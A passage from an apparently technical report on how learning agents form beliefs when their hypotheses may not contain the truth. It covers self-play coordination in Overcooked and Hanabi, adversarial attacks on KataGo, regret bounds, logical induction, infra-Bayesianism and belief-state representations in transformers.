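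The deterministic menus don't meet even the weak requirement that an agent give every finite history positive probability. For any fixed sequence of the agent's actions, eight deterministic strategies allow at most eight sequences of replies, whereas an opponent with two actions can produce 1,024 sequences in 10 rounds. The language model can still name a strategy after a sequence that none of them allows, but Bayes' rule no longer determines which one it should name.

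Kang's code has a backup method that calculates the weights with a formula and keeps every action's probability at or above one in a million. This gives every finite history a positive probability, but that isn't enough for a grain of truth, as with the forecaster who always gave heads 0.6. If an opponent follows a listed strategy but slips at random in 1% of rounds, even the correct strategy on the list has an expected excess loss of about 0.08 nats in every round.

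### When almost correct beliefs lead to bad play

Kang also excludes the strategy of always cooperating from the menus because, while both players cooperate, it predicts the same actions as grim trigger, so no evidence could distinguish the two. But the best response to a player who always cooperates is to defect in every round, whereas the best response to grim trigger is to cooperate.

Suppose the opponent plays grim trigger, and an agent puts 99% of its weight on that strategy and 1% on unconditional cooperation. With a discount factor of 0.75, cooperating forever is worth 12 points. Defecting forever is worth 20 points against an unconditional cooperator and 5 against grim trigger, or 5.15 in expectation. An agent that maximized its expected payoff would therefore cooperate.

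A sampling agent cooperates only if it draws grim trigger. If two such agents redraw every round, as they do in the experiments, the probability that neither defects in 200 rounds is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or less than 2%. If each drew once and stuck to its plan, the probability would be 98%. Kang's corollary about sampling agents assumes that they carry out the plans they draw, so it doesn't cover agents that redraw every round unless the weight on wrong strategies vanishes quickly.

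The agents' beliefs in this example contain a grain of truth, and their forecasts are nearly perfect along the cooperative path. Cooperation breaks down because of how the agents turn those beliefs into actions.

The experiments with unknown payoffs also include the truth by design. Each agent sees only its own payoffs, with random noise. For every combination of actions, it considers nine possible average payoffs, which range from two standard deviations of the noise below the true value to two above it and include the true value itself. The sampling rule's target scores fall to between 73% and 79%, which Kang attributes to the agents having to learn payoffs and coordinate at the same time. A misspecified model of the payoffs can't explain the drop, since the true payoffs are always among the candidates.

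### Partners who do not share the agent's conventions

Networks trained by self-play, meaning with copies of themselves, often fail with other partners. Micah Carroll and colleagues showed this in 2019 with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two players share a kitchen and earn points by putting onions in a pot, plating the soup and delivering it. They have to divide the work and keep out of each other's way.

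Agents trained by self-play scored very well with copies of themselves. When Carroll and colleagues paired them with a network that imitated recorded human play, the self-play agents did significantly worse than agents trained with a model of human players. Tests with real people showed the same pattern, but it was weaker.

Carroll and colleagues also replaced the trained agents with a planning algorithm. Giving the planner a model of a human partner helped only when that exact model controlled the partner. This suggests that the problem is the agent's belief about its partner, because the same kind of planner succeeded or failed depending on which model it was given.

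Hengyuan Hu and colleagues published a game in 2020 that shows how self-play produces such beliefs. Two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, they score 1 point for any of the first nine and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise they score nothing. Self-play settles on one of the nine, and each copy correctly predicts the other. But a second pair trained separately will probably settle on a different lever. If an agent from one pair plays with an agent from the other, the chance of a match is 1/9, so the expected score is about 0.11.

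Choosing the tenth lever would score 0.9 with any partner who reasoned the same way. Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, makes agents find this solution by randomly relabelling the interchangeable parts of the game for each player during training. The nine equal levers then have no stable names, so the agents can't rely on an arbitrary choice among them.

"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination also tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, in which players see everyone's cards but their own. Agents trained with a strong self-play method scored about 24 with their training partners, but only about 2.5 with agents from separate training runs. Other-play raised the score with agents from separate runs to about 15, and to about 22 when agents were also trained to predict their own cards. With human partners, the combined method averaged nearly 16 points,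 against about 9 for the self-play agents.

Hanabi agents have to interpret each other's hints, whose meaning depends on the players' conventions. An agent that expects the wrong convention will draw false conclusions about its own cards, however well it plans. Other-play trains the agent on conventions that other agents are more likely to share, but it doesn't make the agent consider more conventions while it plays.

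### Amateur tactics against superhuman Go programs

Go is different because a perfect player wouldn't need to know anything about its opponent. Each player sees the whole board and one player's gain is the other's loss, so some strategy guarantees the best achievable result against anyone. An opponent's mistakes can only help a player who follows that strategy, whereas in Overcooked a partner's mistakes can ruin a plan that relied on them.

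Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained adversarial programs that beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, in more than 97% of games when KataGo searched deeply enough to be superhuman. These adversaries lose to human amateurs. Their most effective tactic is to let KataGo form a large ring of connected stones, then surround and capture it. KataGo typically doesn't detect the threat until it is too late to save the stones.

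People can use the tactic too. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the team, won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo without computer assistance during the games.

KataGo learned from self-play, where such rings rarely led to a capture. Its estimates of who was winning were extremely accurate in the positions that self-play produced but badly wrong in those the adversaries steered it into. In this report's terms, the network was approximately realizable only on the self-play distribution.

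The error is therefore mainly a mistaken belief about the board rather than about the opponent's strategy. The search did not correct it. KataGo's search uses the network's outputs to choose which moves to explore for both sides, so it can miss a threat that the network evaluates as harmless.

The adversaries had a much easier prediction problem than KataGo did. KataGo's weights were frozen while the adversaries trained, and their search used KataGo's own network to predict its replies, so their model of the opponent was nearly correct by construction. If KataGo had been learning at the same time, the adversaries' predictions could have become outdated.

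In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences for KataGo. They trained one version on positions that contained the known attack, trained another in repeated rounds against new adversaries, and replaced the usual type of network with a vision transformer in a third. Some of these versions stopped the attacks they had trained against, but new adversaries still won 91%, 81% and 78% of their games against the three versions, respectively.

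Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same ring tactic. So although the designers knew what kind of position the network misjudged, adding examples of it to the training data did not teach the network a rule that covered other positions of that kind. The defended programs may have been able to represent such a rule, but they didn't learn it.

### Training with a wider range of players

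Training with more varied partners helps in cooperative games. In 2021, DJ Strouse and colleagues trained an agent to play Overcooked with many self-play agents, including copies saved early and halfway through their training. When paired with unfamiliar people, it scored higher than both ordinary self-play agents and an agent trained with a network that imitated humans. The partly trained copies mattered because they gave the agent practice with clumsy partners.

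In 2025, Kunal Jha and colleagues trained agents by self-play, varying the kitchen rather than the partner. The agents trained on a vast number of automatically generated tasks, and then outperformed competing methods when they worked with people. This suggests that an agent can learn something general about cooperation without meeting a wide range of partners, because habits that depend on one kitchen don't help in the next. We therefore can't fully predict whom an agent can work with from its training partners alone.

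Neither experiment isolates the agents' beliefs. An agent may do well with many partners because it identifies each one from its behaviour, or because it has learned a cautious routine that suits most of them. Having the agent predict its partner's next action and comparing its forecasts with a Bayesian's would help to distinguish these explanations.

Partners that learn are harder to include in an agent's model. Some reinforcement learning methods try to anticipate how an agent's actions will affect what other agents learn. Meulemans and colleagues observe that these methods often implicitly assume that the other agents don't do the same. If every agent uses a method that makes this assumption, each agent's model excludes all the others.

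*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) describes a method that learns a model of the other player from examples of play. A sequence model first trains on 200,000 prisoner's dilemma games, each 100 rounds long, between randomly chosen players that look up their action probabilities in a table. To choose an action, the agent uses the sequence model to simulate the next 15 rounds and estimates what each action would earn.

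The first stage gives the model an implicit prior over tables. If a player's action probabilities depend only on what both players did in the previous round, the table has four entries, not counting the opening move. Over 100 rounds, each entry is used about 25 times on average, which is enough to estimate a probability to within about 0.1. So the model can plausibly infer an unfamiliar table from context, provided all four situations occur during the game.

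But an agent that simulates the future isn't a table of this kind. The method therefore alternates between training and play. In each phase, the researchers train a new sequence model from random weights, use it to play 20,000 more games in the environment, and add those games to the data for the next phase. The training data gradually come to include games played by agents that plan with a sequence model.

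If the original games stay in the data, they still make up half of it after ten phases. Each new model also learns from games played by earlier agents, then changes its own play in response. Its forecasts of another agent from the same phase will be accurate only if play changes little from one phase to the next. If play keeps changing, the training data never includes the current opponent, and the model has to extrapolate from earlier agents.

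## What can be guaranteed without assuming realizability?

A learner can't check that its hypothesis class contains the truth, and if its opponents keep changing, it should expect that the class doesn't. The learner can still have a guarantee relative to the best hypothesis in the class.

Suppose a class has 1,000 classifiers, and we measure the error rate of each on the same 10,000 independent examples. Hoeffding's inequality gives a 99% chance that every measured rate is within 2.5 percentage points of the true one. The classifier with the lowest measured rate then has a true error rate at most about 5 points above that of the best in the class. This agnostic guarantee still requires the examples to be independent draws from the distribution that the classifier will face in use.

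### Prediction with expert advice

A learner that keeps updating can have guarantees without assuming realizability. In prediction with expert advice, the learner has N "experts", which can be models, people or fixed rules. In each round it picks an expert at random, follows that expert's advice, and then sees a loss between 0 and 1 for every expert. The losses can come from any source, even an adversary who knows everything except the learner's next random choice.

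The exponential weights method picks an expert with probability proportional to exp(−ηL), where L is the expert's total loss so far and η is a learning rate. Nick Littlestone, Manfred Warmuth and Volodya Vovk developed methods of this kind around 1990.

To bound the regret, let W be the sum of exp(−ηL) over all experts, which starts at N. Each round multiplies W by the average of exp(−ηℓ) under the learner's probabilities, where ℓ is an expert's loss in that round. By a lemma of Hoeffding's, this factor is at most exp(−η times the learner's expected loss, plus η²/8). W is also at least as large as any one of its terms, including that of the best expert. If the learner's total expected loss after n rounds is L̂ and the best expert's total loss is L*, then

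$$e^{-\eta L^*}\ \le\ W_n\ \le\ N\exp\Big(-\eta\hat L+\frac{n\eta^2}{8}\Big),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat L-L^*\ \le\ \frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta n}{8}.$$

The right side is smallest at η = √(8 ln N / n), where it equals √(n ln N / 2).

With 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, η is 0.074 and the regret is at most 186, or 0.019 per round. A million experts would raise the bound only to 263. If we counted every setting of 70 billion 16-bit weights as an expert, the bound on regret per round would fall below 0.1 after about 39 trillion rounds, although no learner could evaluate all those networks.

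With log loss and η = 1, Bayes' rule with an equal prior on every expert gives the same weights, so the ln(1/w) bound limits the regret of the averaged forecast to ln N. Other losses usually require a lower learning rate, as the repair for misspecified regression did.

### When the best model is bad

Low regret doesn't help much if every expert predicts badly. The learner with the 1/3 and 2/3 coins is never more than 1 bit behind the better expert, yet its expected excess loss over 10,000 tosses of a fair coin was about 810 bits. Adding a third expert that always gives heads a probability of 1/2 would cut the excess to at most 1.6 bits.

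Brittany Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) describes a harder sequence of 1 head, then 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on. A Bayesian learner that assumes a coin with a fixed but unknown bias gives heads a probability close to the share of heads so far. At the end of each block, it gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that won't appear in the next block. If it always guesses the likelier side, it is wrong about a third of the time, however long it watches. Always guessing heads or always guessing tails is no better.

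This learner needs experts that switch sides. The first million or so tosses contain 20 blocks, so an expert that switches 19 times at the right moments makes no mistakes. There are about e²²⁵ ways to place the switches, and exponential weights with an expert for each would make at most about 10,900 mistakes in expectation, or 1% of the tosses. In 1998, Mark Herbster and Warmuth showed how to get nearly the same guarantee while storing only one weight for each side.

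### When actions change what the learner sees

Regret compares the learner with an expert on the losses that actually occurred, which can be misleading if the learner's actions influenced those losses. Suppose a player in Kalai and Lehrer's prisoner's dilemma defects for 100 rounds against tit-for-tat. It gets 4 points in the first round and 1 in each of the others, for a total of 103. If we hold the opponent's moves fixed, always cooperating would have earned 3 points, so the player has no regret. But tit-for-tat would have answered cooperation with cooperation, so always cooperating would have earned the player 300.

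In 2012, Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari introduced the term policy regret for the comparison that accounts for such reactions. They proved that no method can guarantee low policy regret against an opponent with unlimited memory. For example, one of two opening moves might bring a reward of 1 in every later round and the other a reward of 0. A learner that doesn't know which is which can't recover from the wrong choice.

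A learner that acts also tends to see less, because it may observe only the reward of the action it took. In that case, as Kosoy (2024) notes in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, the best achievable regret is proportional to √(An), where A is the number of actions and n is the number of rounds. With 1,000 actions and 10,000 rounds, this is about 3,200, ignoring constants, compared with 186 when the learner sees every loss.

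### Players without beliefs about each other

Suppose every player in a repeated game has regret of at most R after n rounds, and we draw one of those rounds at random. By the definition of regret, no player could have gained more than R/n in expectation by committing to a fixed action before the draw. A distribution of joint actions is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player can expect to gain anything this way. So if R/n goes to zero as n grows, the distribution of joint actions over the rounds played approaches the set of these equilibria, even if no player has any beliefs about the others.

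Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium, from 1974, is more demanding. A mediator draws a joint action and privately tells each player its own part, and no player can gain by doing something else. Suppose two drivers meet at a junction. Each gets 6 if both wait and 0 if both go. If only one goes, that driver gets 7 and the other gets 2. The mediator picks one of three outcomes with equal probability: both wait, only the first driver goes, or only the second driver goes. A driver told to wait knows that the other is equally likely to wait or go, so waiting is worth 4 on average and going 3.5. A driver told to go knows that the other will wait, so going is worth 7 and waiting 6. On average each driver gets 5, compared with 4.67 in the Nash equilibrium where both randomize independently.

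Repeated play can replace the mediator. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra (1997) and Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell (2000) found methods whose average play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. A player using such a method also has no regret in the long run, meaning that it could not have raised its average payoff by replacing one action with another every time it played the first, such as by waiting on all the occasions when it went.

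Nachbar's theorem and Foster and Young's theorem don't rule this out, because they apply to players who forecast each other's actions. In matching pennies, players with vanishing regret get the equilibrium payoff on average and show heads about half the time in the long run. Their strategies in individual rounds may circle the equilibrium without converging to it.

However, players who ignore how others will react can miss out on cooperation. In Kalai and Lehrer's prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns exactly 1 point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. A player's regret for not always defecting is therefore the number of rounds in which it cooperated. With two actions and payoffs between 0 and 4, exponential weights guarantees a regret of at most about 235 over 10,000 rounds, so each player using it cooperates in at most about that many rounds on average. Players whose beliefs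 covered the grim-trigger strategies could have cooperated in every round.

### Forecasts that no efficient trader can exploit

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues describe a predictor, called a logical inductor, that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, such as a claim about a distant digit of π, before anyone has proved or disproved them. It treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. Polynomial-time programs called traders buy and sell shares at these prices every day. The logical inductor sets its prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

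Suppose a program prints a long sequence in which every second bit is 0 and the other bits have no pattern that a fast program could detect. One trader buys a share in "this bit is 0" whenever the price for one of the regular bits is below 99 cents, and waits for it to pay out before buying again. It makes at least a cent on every share, so if the price kept falling below 99 cents, its profits would be unlimited. The inductor's forecasts for the regular bits must therefore approach certainty, even though the trader doesn't predict the other bits and no trader has to predict the whole sequence.

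Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that meets this condition, but it is far too slow to use. It considers more traders every day, searches by brute force for prices that none of them can exploit, and checks how each trader's bets would turn out under every combination of truth values. A hundred undecided statements have about 10³⁰ combinations. The guarantee also applies only in the long run, so the forecasts may be poor for a very long time.

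### Beliefs that leave part of the world open

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel proposed infra-Bayesianism in 2020, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, as a way for agents to learn when none of their hypotheses describes the whole environment. Each hypothesis, often called a law, constrains what can happen but doesn't need to give a probability to everything. A law assigns each action a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions. The agent picks the action with the highest expected reward under the worst distribution in that action's set.

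Kosoy illustrates the rule with Daniel Ellsberg's urns. One urn has 50 red and 50 black balls, and another has 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People typically pay less for a $100 bet on either color from the unknown urn than for the same bet on the known one. No single prior explains both choices, because its probabilities for red and black must add up to one. But if an agent's credal set contains every probability of red from 40% to 60%, each bet on the unknown urn is worth $40 to it, compared with $50 for the known urn.

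Gelb gives an example in which a Bayesian loses money. Omega, a very good predictor, has two yes-or-no questions whose answers are independent and equally likely to be yes or no. Omega asks one of them, and the Bayesian can refuse to bet or bet on an answer, winning $1.10 if right and losing $1 if wrong. The Bayesian thinks Omega's choice of question is unrelated to whether the bet will win, so it expects to gain 5 cents by betting. But Omega always asks a question that the Bayesian will get wrong, if there is one. There is such a question three quarters of the time, so the Bayesian loses 47.5 cents on average. An infra-Bayesian agent whose credal set includes every way Omega might choose would refuse to bet.

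A Bayesian could avoid the loss by considering that Omega's choice of question might depend on the answers the Bayesian will give. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't need to know how Omega chooses, but it also refuses a good bet when Omega picks the question by tossing a coin.

### A sequence with a rule for half of its bits

Infra-Bayesian learning is easiest to see in a sequence of bit pairs. Each pair has a free bit, which can be anything, followed by a ruled bit, which is always 0. An agent sees the free bit, then either guesses the ruled bit or passes. A correct guess earns 1 point, a wrong guess 0, and a pass 0.7.

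Suppose a Bayesian agent puts half its prior weight on hypothesis H, under which free bits are fair coin tosses and ruled bits are always 0. It spreads the other half over hypotheses H₁, H₂, …, with weights 1/4, 1/8, …. Under Hₖ, every free bit is 1, and the ruled bits are 0 until pair k, whose ruled bit is 1.

Now suppose every free bit is 1. Just before the k-th ruled bit, H's weight has halved k times, and the data have eliminated the hypotheses before Hₖ. By the formula for the weights, H has a third of the remaining weight, Hₖ has a third, and all the later hypotheses together have a third. The agent therefore gives a 1 a probability of 1/3 at every ruled bit, so it passes forever and never learns that the ruled bits are 0.

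Its total log loss is still no higher than H's. It loses 0.585 bits on each ruled bit, where H loses nothing, and 0.415 bits on each free bit, where H loses 1 bit. The regret bound therefore holds, but only because its lower loss on the free bits offsets its higher loss on the ruled bits, which are the only ones that affect the agent's reward.

An infra-Bayesian agent could instead have a list of laws that each fix all the ruled bits and leave the free bits open. It follows the first law on the list that the data haven't contradicted. A false law gives correct guesses until the data contradict it, so if the true law is tenth on the list, the agent makes at most nine wrong guesses, whatever the free bits are.

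A Bayesian predictor could do the same by ignoring the free bits, if it knew which ones they were. A better prior can also prevent the failure. In 2011, Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved that a normalized version of Solomonoff's predictor, whose hypotheses are all programs weighted by simplicity, learns a computable rule like this one whatever the free bits are. They left open what happens if the rule is random, for example if each bit it governs is 0 with a probability of 80%.

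*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) applies the idea of partial rules to prediction. The learner may name several labels, and its answer counts as correct if it includes the label that occurs and no label that the true hypothesis rules out. Depending on the hypothesis class, the best achievable number of mistakes over N rounds is constant, proportional to √N, or proportional to N, up to logarithmic factors. In *Stringological sequence prediction II* (2026), which is about predicting sequences of symbols, hypotheses can also allow several labels.

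### Updating a set of distributions

Applying Bayes' rule separately to each distribution in a credal set can make an agent abandon a good plan. Suppose an agent may see a signal. If no signal appears, the agent gets 1 point. If the signal appears, the agent can take a safe 0.5 points or a gamble that yields 1 point or nothing. The agent's credal set contains two distributions, A and B, and their mixtures. Under A, the signal has a 10% chance of appearing and the gamble always fails. Under B, the signal has a 90% chance of appearing and the gamble succeeds 90% of the time.

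| Plan if the signal appears | Expected points under A | Expected points under B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Take the safe option | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Before seeing the signal, the agent prefers to gamble. If it sees the signal and updates each distribution by Bayes' rule, the worst case for gambling becomes 0, so it takes the safe option.

Kosoy and Appel's update rule prevents this by keeping two extra numbers for each distribution: the probability that the distribution gave to the signal, and the expected reward from the cases where the signal doesn't appear. These are 0.1 and 0.9 for A, and 0.9 and 0.1 for B. For each distribution, the agent multiplies a plan's expected reward after the signal by the first number and adds the second. This gives the same worst cases as in the table, so the agent still gambles. A final rescaling keeps the values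 between 0 and 1 without changing their order.

The probabilities also let the agent learn from evidence. If a distribution assigned the observations a very low probability, the agent's choices now hardly affect its total under that distribution, so the distribution has less influence on the decision.

### What the regret bounds cover

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, weaken realizability to the condition that the environment obeys some law in the class. After every history, the distribution of outcomes must lie in the credal set that the law gives for the agent's action, but it can change from round to round and depend on what the agent did before. If M is a law, r the reward and T the number of rounds, the regret is

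$$\max_{\theta\,\models\, M}\Big(T\max_a\min_{\mu\in M(a)}\mathbb E_\mu[r]-\mathbb E_\theta\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T r_t\Big]\Big),$$

where θ ranges over the environments that obey M. The agent's target is the best reward it could guarantee in every round if it knew the law. Several laws can be true at once, and an agent with low regret for all of them does about as well as the most favourable one guarantees. The law that anything can happen is always true, but it guarantees only the worst possible reward.

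Appel and Kosoy chose this target, which is lower than the best policy in hindsight, because earlier work had proved that regret relative to the best action in hindsight can grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

Kosoy's 2024 thesis proves regret bounds for credal sets that depend linearly on unknown parameters. In one example, an agent times a city's traffic lights. Residents of one neighbourhood make a steady number of leisure trips, but how they divide them between the beach and the cinema is unpredictable and may depend on the lights. The agent learns the total and prepares for the worst division. Its regret grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors.

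Appel and Kosoy improve the dependence on the number of parameters from quadratic to linear. For sequential problems with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, they also give a regret bound of order H√(S³AT) after T episodes, up to logarithmic factors. With 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, the bound is about 0.7 per episode after a million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, which is nearly uninformative because the total reward in an episode is at most about 1. After 100 million episodes, the bound is 0.07 per episode. An earlier bound that grew as T^(2/3) is lower in this example until about 50 million episodes.

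Appel and Kosoy's estimation method works like a prediction market, an idea inspired partly by logical induction. Each law has a bettor that profits if the law is true and the market's forecasts violate it. Another bettor profits when the forecasts are too optimistic, which is necessary because a forecast can obey a true law and still be wrong. For example, if the law is that an action earns at least 0.7 and it actually earns 0.8, a forecast of 0.9 obeys the law but is too high. The algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient one can match its √T growth.

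### The first implementation

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) presents what its abstract calls the first implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. The agent handles only repeated choices with finitely many outcomes. When given a single distribution instead of a credal set, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four test problems, as expected.

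In the next test, the chance of a reward could change every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for action 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for action 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always took action 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Its regret is at most 0.3 per round, compared with 0.5 for an agent that always takes action 1. The paper acknowledges that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also take action 2.

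The infra-Bayesian agent keeps taking action 2 even if action 1 always does better, which the paper considers correct because an adversary could be setting a trap. But Exp3, a version of exponential weights that needs to see only the reward of the action taken, would earn an average reward within about 0.02 of the better action's over 10,000 rounds. This bound also guarantees Exp3 an average reward of about 0.38, even against an adversary. The paper compares its agent only with Bayesian ones, so it omits a method with a stronger guarantee for this problem.

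Another test used Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will take that box alone and leave another box containing $1. The agent followed the best policy, taking only the closed box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55%. At 90% accuracy, this earns $9 on average, compared with $2 for taking both boxes. The agent already knew the payoffs and the accuracy, so the test did not require it to learn anything.

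In the last test, one action had a 70% chance of a reward of 1 and the other had a 30% chance, but the agent didn't know which was which. In "risky" worlds, the better-looking action also had a small chance of losing 1,000 points. The reported results match runs of 100 rounds with a 1% chance of this catastrophe each time. The infra-Bayesian agent had ordinary prior probabilities for which action was better, but none for whether the world was risky. The table gives the results for agents that always took the action that looked best.

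| Worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, prior of 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% risky | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution loses it almost the whole difference in points between the two actions. Avoiding the better-looking action loses 0.4 points per round in a safe world and gains 9.6 in a risky one, so it scores higher on average if the probability of a risky world is above 4%. A Bayesian who initially gave a risky world a probability above 4% would also start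 out cautious.

This test also doesn't show what happens when the truth is outside the hypothesis class. The Bayesian with the wrong prior gave risky worlds a weight of 1%, so its prior contained the truth. It did badly because a rare catastrophe takes many rounds to show up, and by then the damage is done.

### Is the guarantee too weak?

Critics of infra-Bayesianism object that its regret bounds allow foolish behaviour whenever things go better than the worst case. In the example with ruled bits, suppose the agent also receives between 0 and 10 points per pair from events that the law doesn't constrain. It can guarantee itself at most 1 point per pair, by guessing the ruled bit correctly. If the other events bring 5 points per pair, an agent that guesses wrong every time still gets 5. Its regret is negative, so the bound doesn't require it to use a rule that it could easily have learned.

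Defenders reply that natural algorithms wouldn't do this. An agent that picks a plausible law and follows the best policy for it would guess wrong only if some plausible law made that worthwhile. This expectation is reasonable, but it depends on the algorithm, and the regret bound doesn't establish it.

Another possible remedy is to add laws about the other events. If the class includes a law under which those events bring at least 5 points per pair, the agent can guarantee itself 6, and wrong guesses then cause regret. But a law about average rewards has to specify a period. If good and bad stretches keep getting longer, like the blocks in Gelb's sequence of coin tosses, any law with a fixed period eventually fails. A law about the average over the agent's whole life would take most of that life to test.

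The critics' other main objection is that useful laws would have to be impractically detailed. The agent's class would need laws that account for most of the good things that happen to the agent, and such laws might be nearly as hard to write down as a full model of the world.

The defence is that a law can still leave out much more than a full model can. *FUNDAMENTALS OF INFRA-BAYESIANISM*, an introductory series, outlines how an agent can merge many states of a detailed model into a few, treat the details as unknown, and keep a performance guarantee for the original model. Such a guarantee is useful only if the worst case within each merged state isn't too bad. The dispute remains unsettled because it is still an open question whether a manageable set of laws would give good guarantees in a realistic environment.

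### Use with large networks

None of the infra-Bayesian results involve a large trained network. The agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* stores a small number of hypotheses explicitly, and the paper lists function approximation, which would include neural networks, as an open problem. Logical induction is too slow to run at any useful scale.

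Regret-based methods have been combined with neural networks in large games. In 2019, Noam Brown and colleagues trained networks to estimate accumulated regrets in poker, where a table of every situation would be too large. The method's performance guarantee includes a term for the networks' errors, so it weakens as those errors grow. Meta's Cicero, which played the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2022, combined a language model of 2.7 billion parameters with a planner that used an algorithm related to exponential weights. The planner also kept its strategies close to those of a network that imitated human players.

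Language models can also have low regret without a separate algorithm. In 2024, Chanwoo Park and colleagues tested models including GPT-4 on online decision problems and repeated games. The models' regret often grew more slowly than the number of rounds, but GPT-4 failed in some simple cases. Unlike the theorem about exponential weights, these tests don't cover every possible sequence of losses.

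The closest thing to a credal set in network training is a method that Shiori Sagawa and colleagues tested in 2020. They divided the training data into known groups and trained image and text classifiers to minimize the loss on the worst group, using exponential weights to emphasize groups with high losses. This hardly helped by itself, because the networks could fit every training example and so had almost no loss on any group. Performance on new examples from the worst group improved substantially only when they added strong regularization, which kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly.

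## Is a network's world model ever realizable in a useful sense?

No method that works without assuming realizability yet gives a strong guarantee for a large network, so it matters how closely networks satisfy the assumption. The network's world model has to match the truth. The world model is whatever in the network predicts how its surroundings evolve, given its actions if it acts.

No network we could build can model the physical world exactly. A hypothesis can be a short law, so it doesn't have to list every molecule, but the network would also have to calculate what the law implies. That is probably infeasible for some events, such as a computer printing the secret prime factors of a huge number. An exact model would also have to include the network itself, and the people and programs that react to its output.

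A world model can be false and still be useful, as Newton's mechanics is. Newton's mechanics gets the drift of Mercury's orbit wrong by 43 arcseconds per century, about a hundredth of a degree, yet it is accurate enough for almost all engineering. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that world models may represent different parts of the world at different levels of abstraction, depending on what helps with prediction and decisions. We therefore have to state what a model needs to get right. The requirement could be a small average error on some distribution of inputs, accuracy about everything that affects an agent's decisions, or accuracy that persists when the task or the world changes.

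### Small error on a stated distribution

The weakest of these requirements is approximate realizability. We can test it by measuring a trained network's error on new inputs from the stated distribution. A low error shows that the class contains a good model, namely the network itself, but a high error doesn't rule one out, because training may have missed better weights. If the error is low, we can rely on the network's average accuracy as long as the inputs keep coming from the same distribution.

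Networks can pass this test convincingly. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each represented as a sequence of positions for its sun and up to ten planets. On new solar systems, its forecasts explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions. Its mean squared error for predictions one step ahead was about 6,000 times lower than that of simply predicting that the planets stay where they are.

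Such a score doesn't show how the network makes its forecasts. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that two networks can perform equally well on the training data but compute their outputs in essentially different ways, and so generalise differently. To find out how networks make their forecasts, researchers have looked inside networks trained on fully understood processes.

### Belief states in networks trained on known processes

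*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) compares transformers with an ideal observer. One of its examples is a process that cycles through a 0, a 1 and a random bit. At first the observer doesn't know the process's position in the cycle, and gives each position a probability of 1/3. If the first symbol is a 1, it was either the fixed 1 or the random bit. The fixed 1 is twice as likely, so the observer now gives a probability of 2/3 to the random bit coming next and 1/3 to the fixed 0. If the next symbol is also a 1, it must be the random bit, and the observer knows that a 0 follows.

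The observer's probabilities for the hidden position are its belief state. If η is the belief state as a row of probabilities, and the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probability of producing symbol x while moving from each hidden state to each other one, the update after seeing x is Bayes' rule:

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1},$$

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the new probabilities sum to one.

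In the first experiment, the process has three hidden states, so each belief state is a point in a triangle. The points that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next symbol and recorded its residual stream, the list of 64 numbers that each layer reads and adds to. When they used linear regression to predict the ideal observer's belief state from these numbers, the predictions reproduced the fractal.

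A regression on 64 numbers might produce a pattern by accident, so the researchers ran several checks. The pattern appeared gradually during training. When they fitted the regression to only 20% of the data, the pattern also appeared on the remaining 80%. When they randomly reassigned the belief states to different inputs, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle.

A second process generates triples of bits, each made of two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An observer who knows that a new triple is starting and one who has just seen its first bit both give a probability of 1/2 that the next bit is 1, but they have different expectations about the bits after it. The transformer represented such belief states differently. Distances between its internal representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² =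 0.95) but matched differences in next-symbol forecasts much less well (R² = 0.31). No single layer contained this structure, so the researchers had to combine all the layers to find it.

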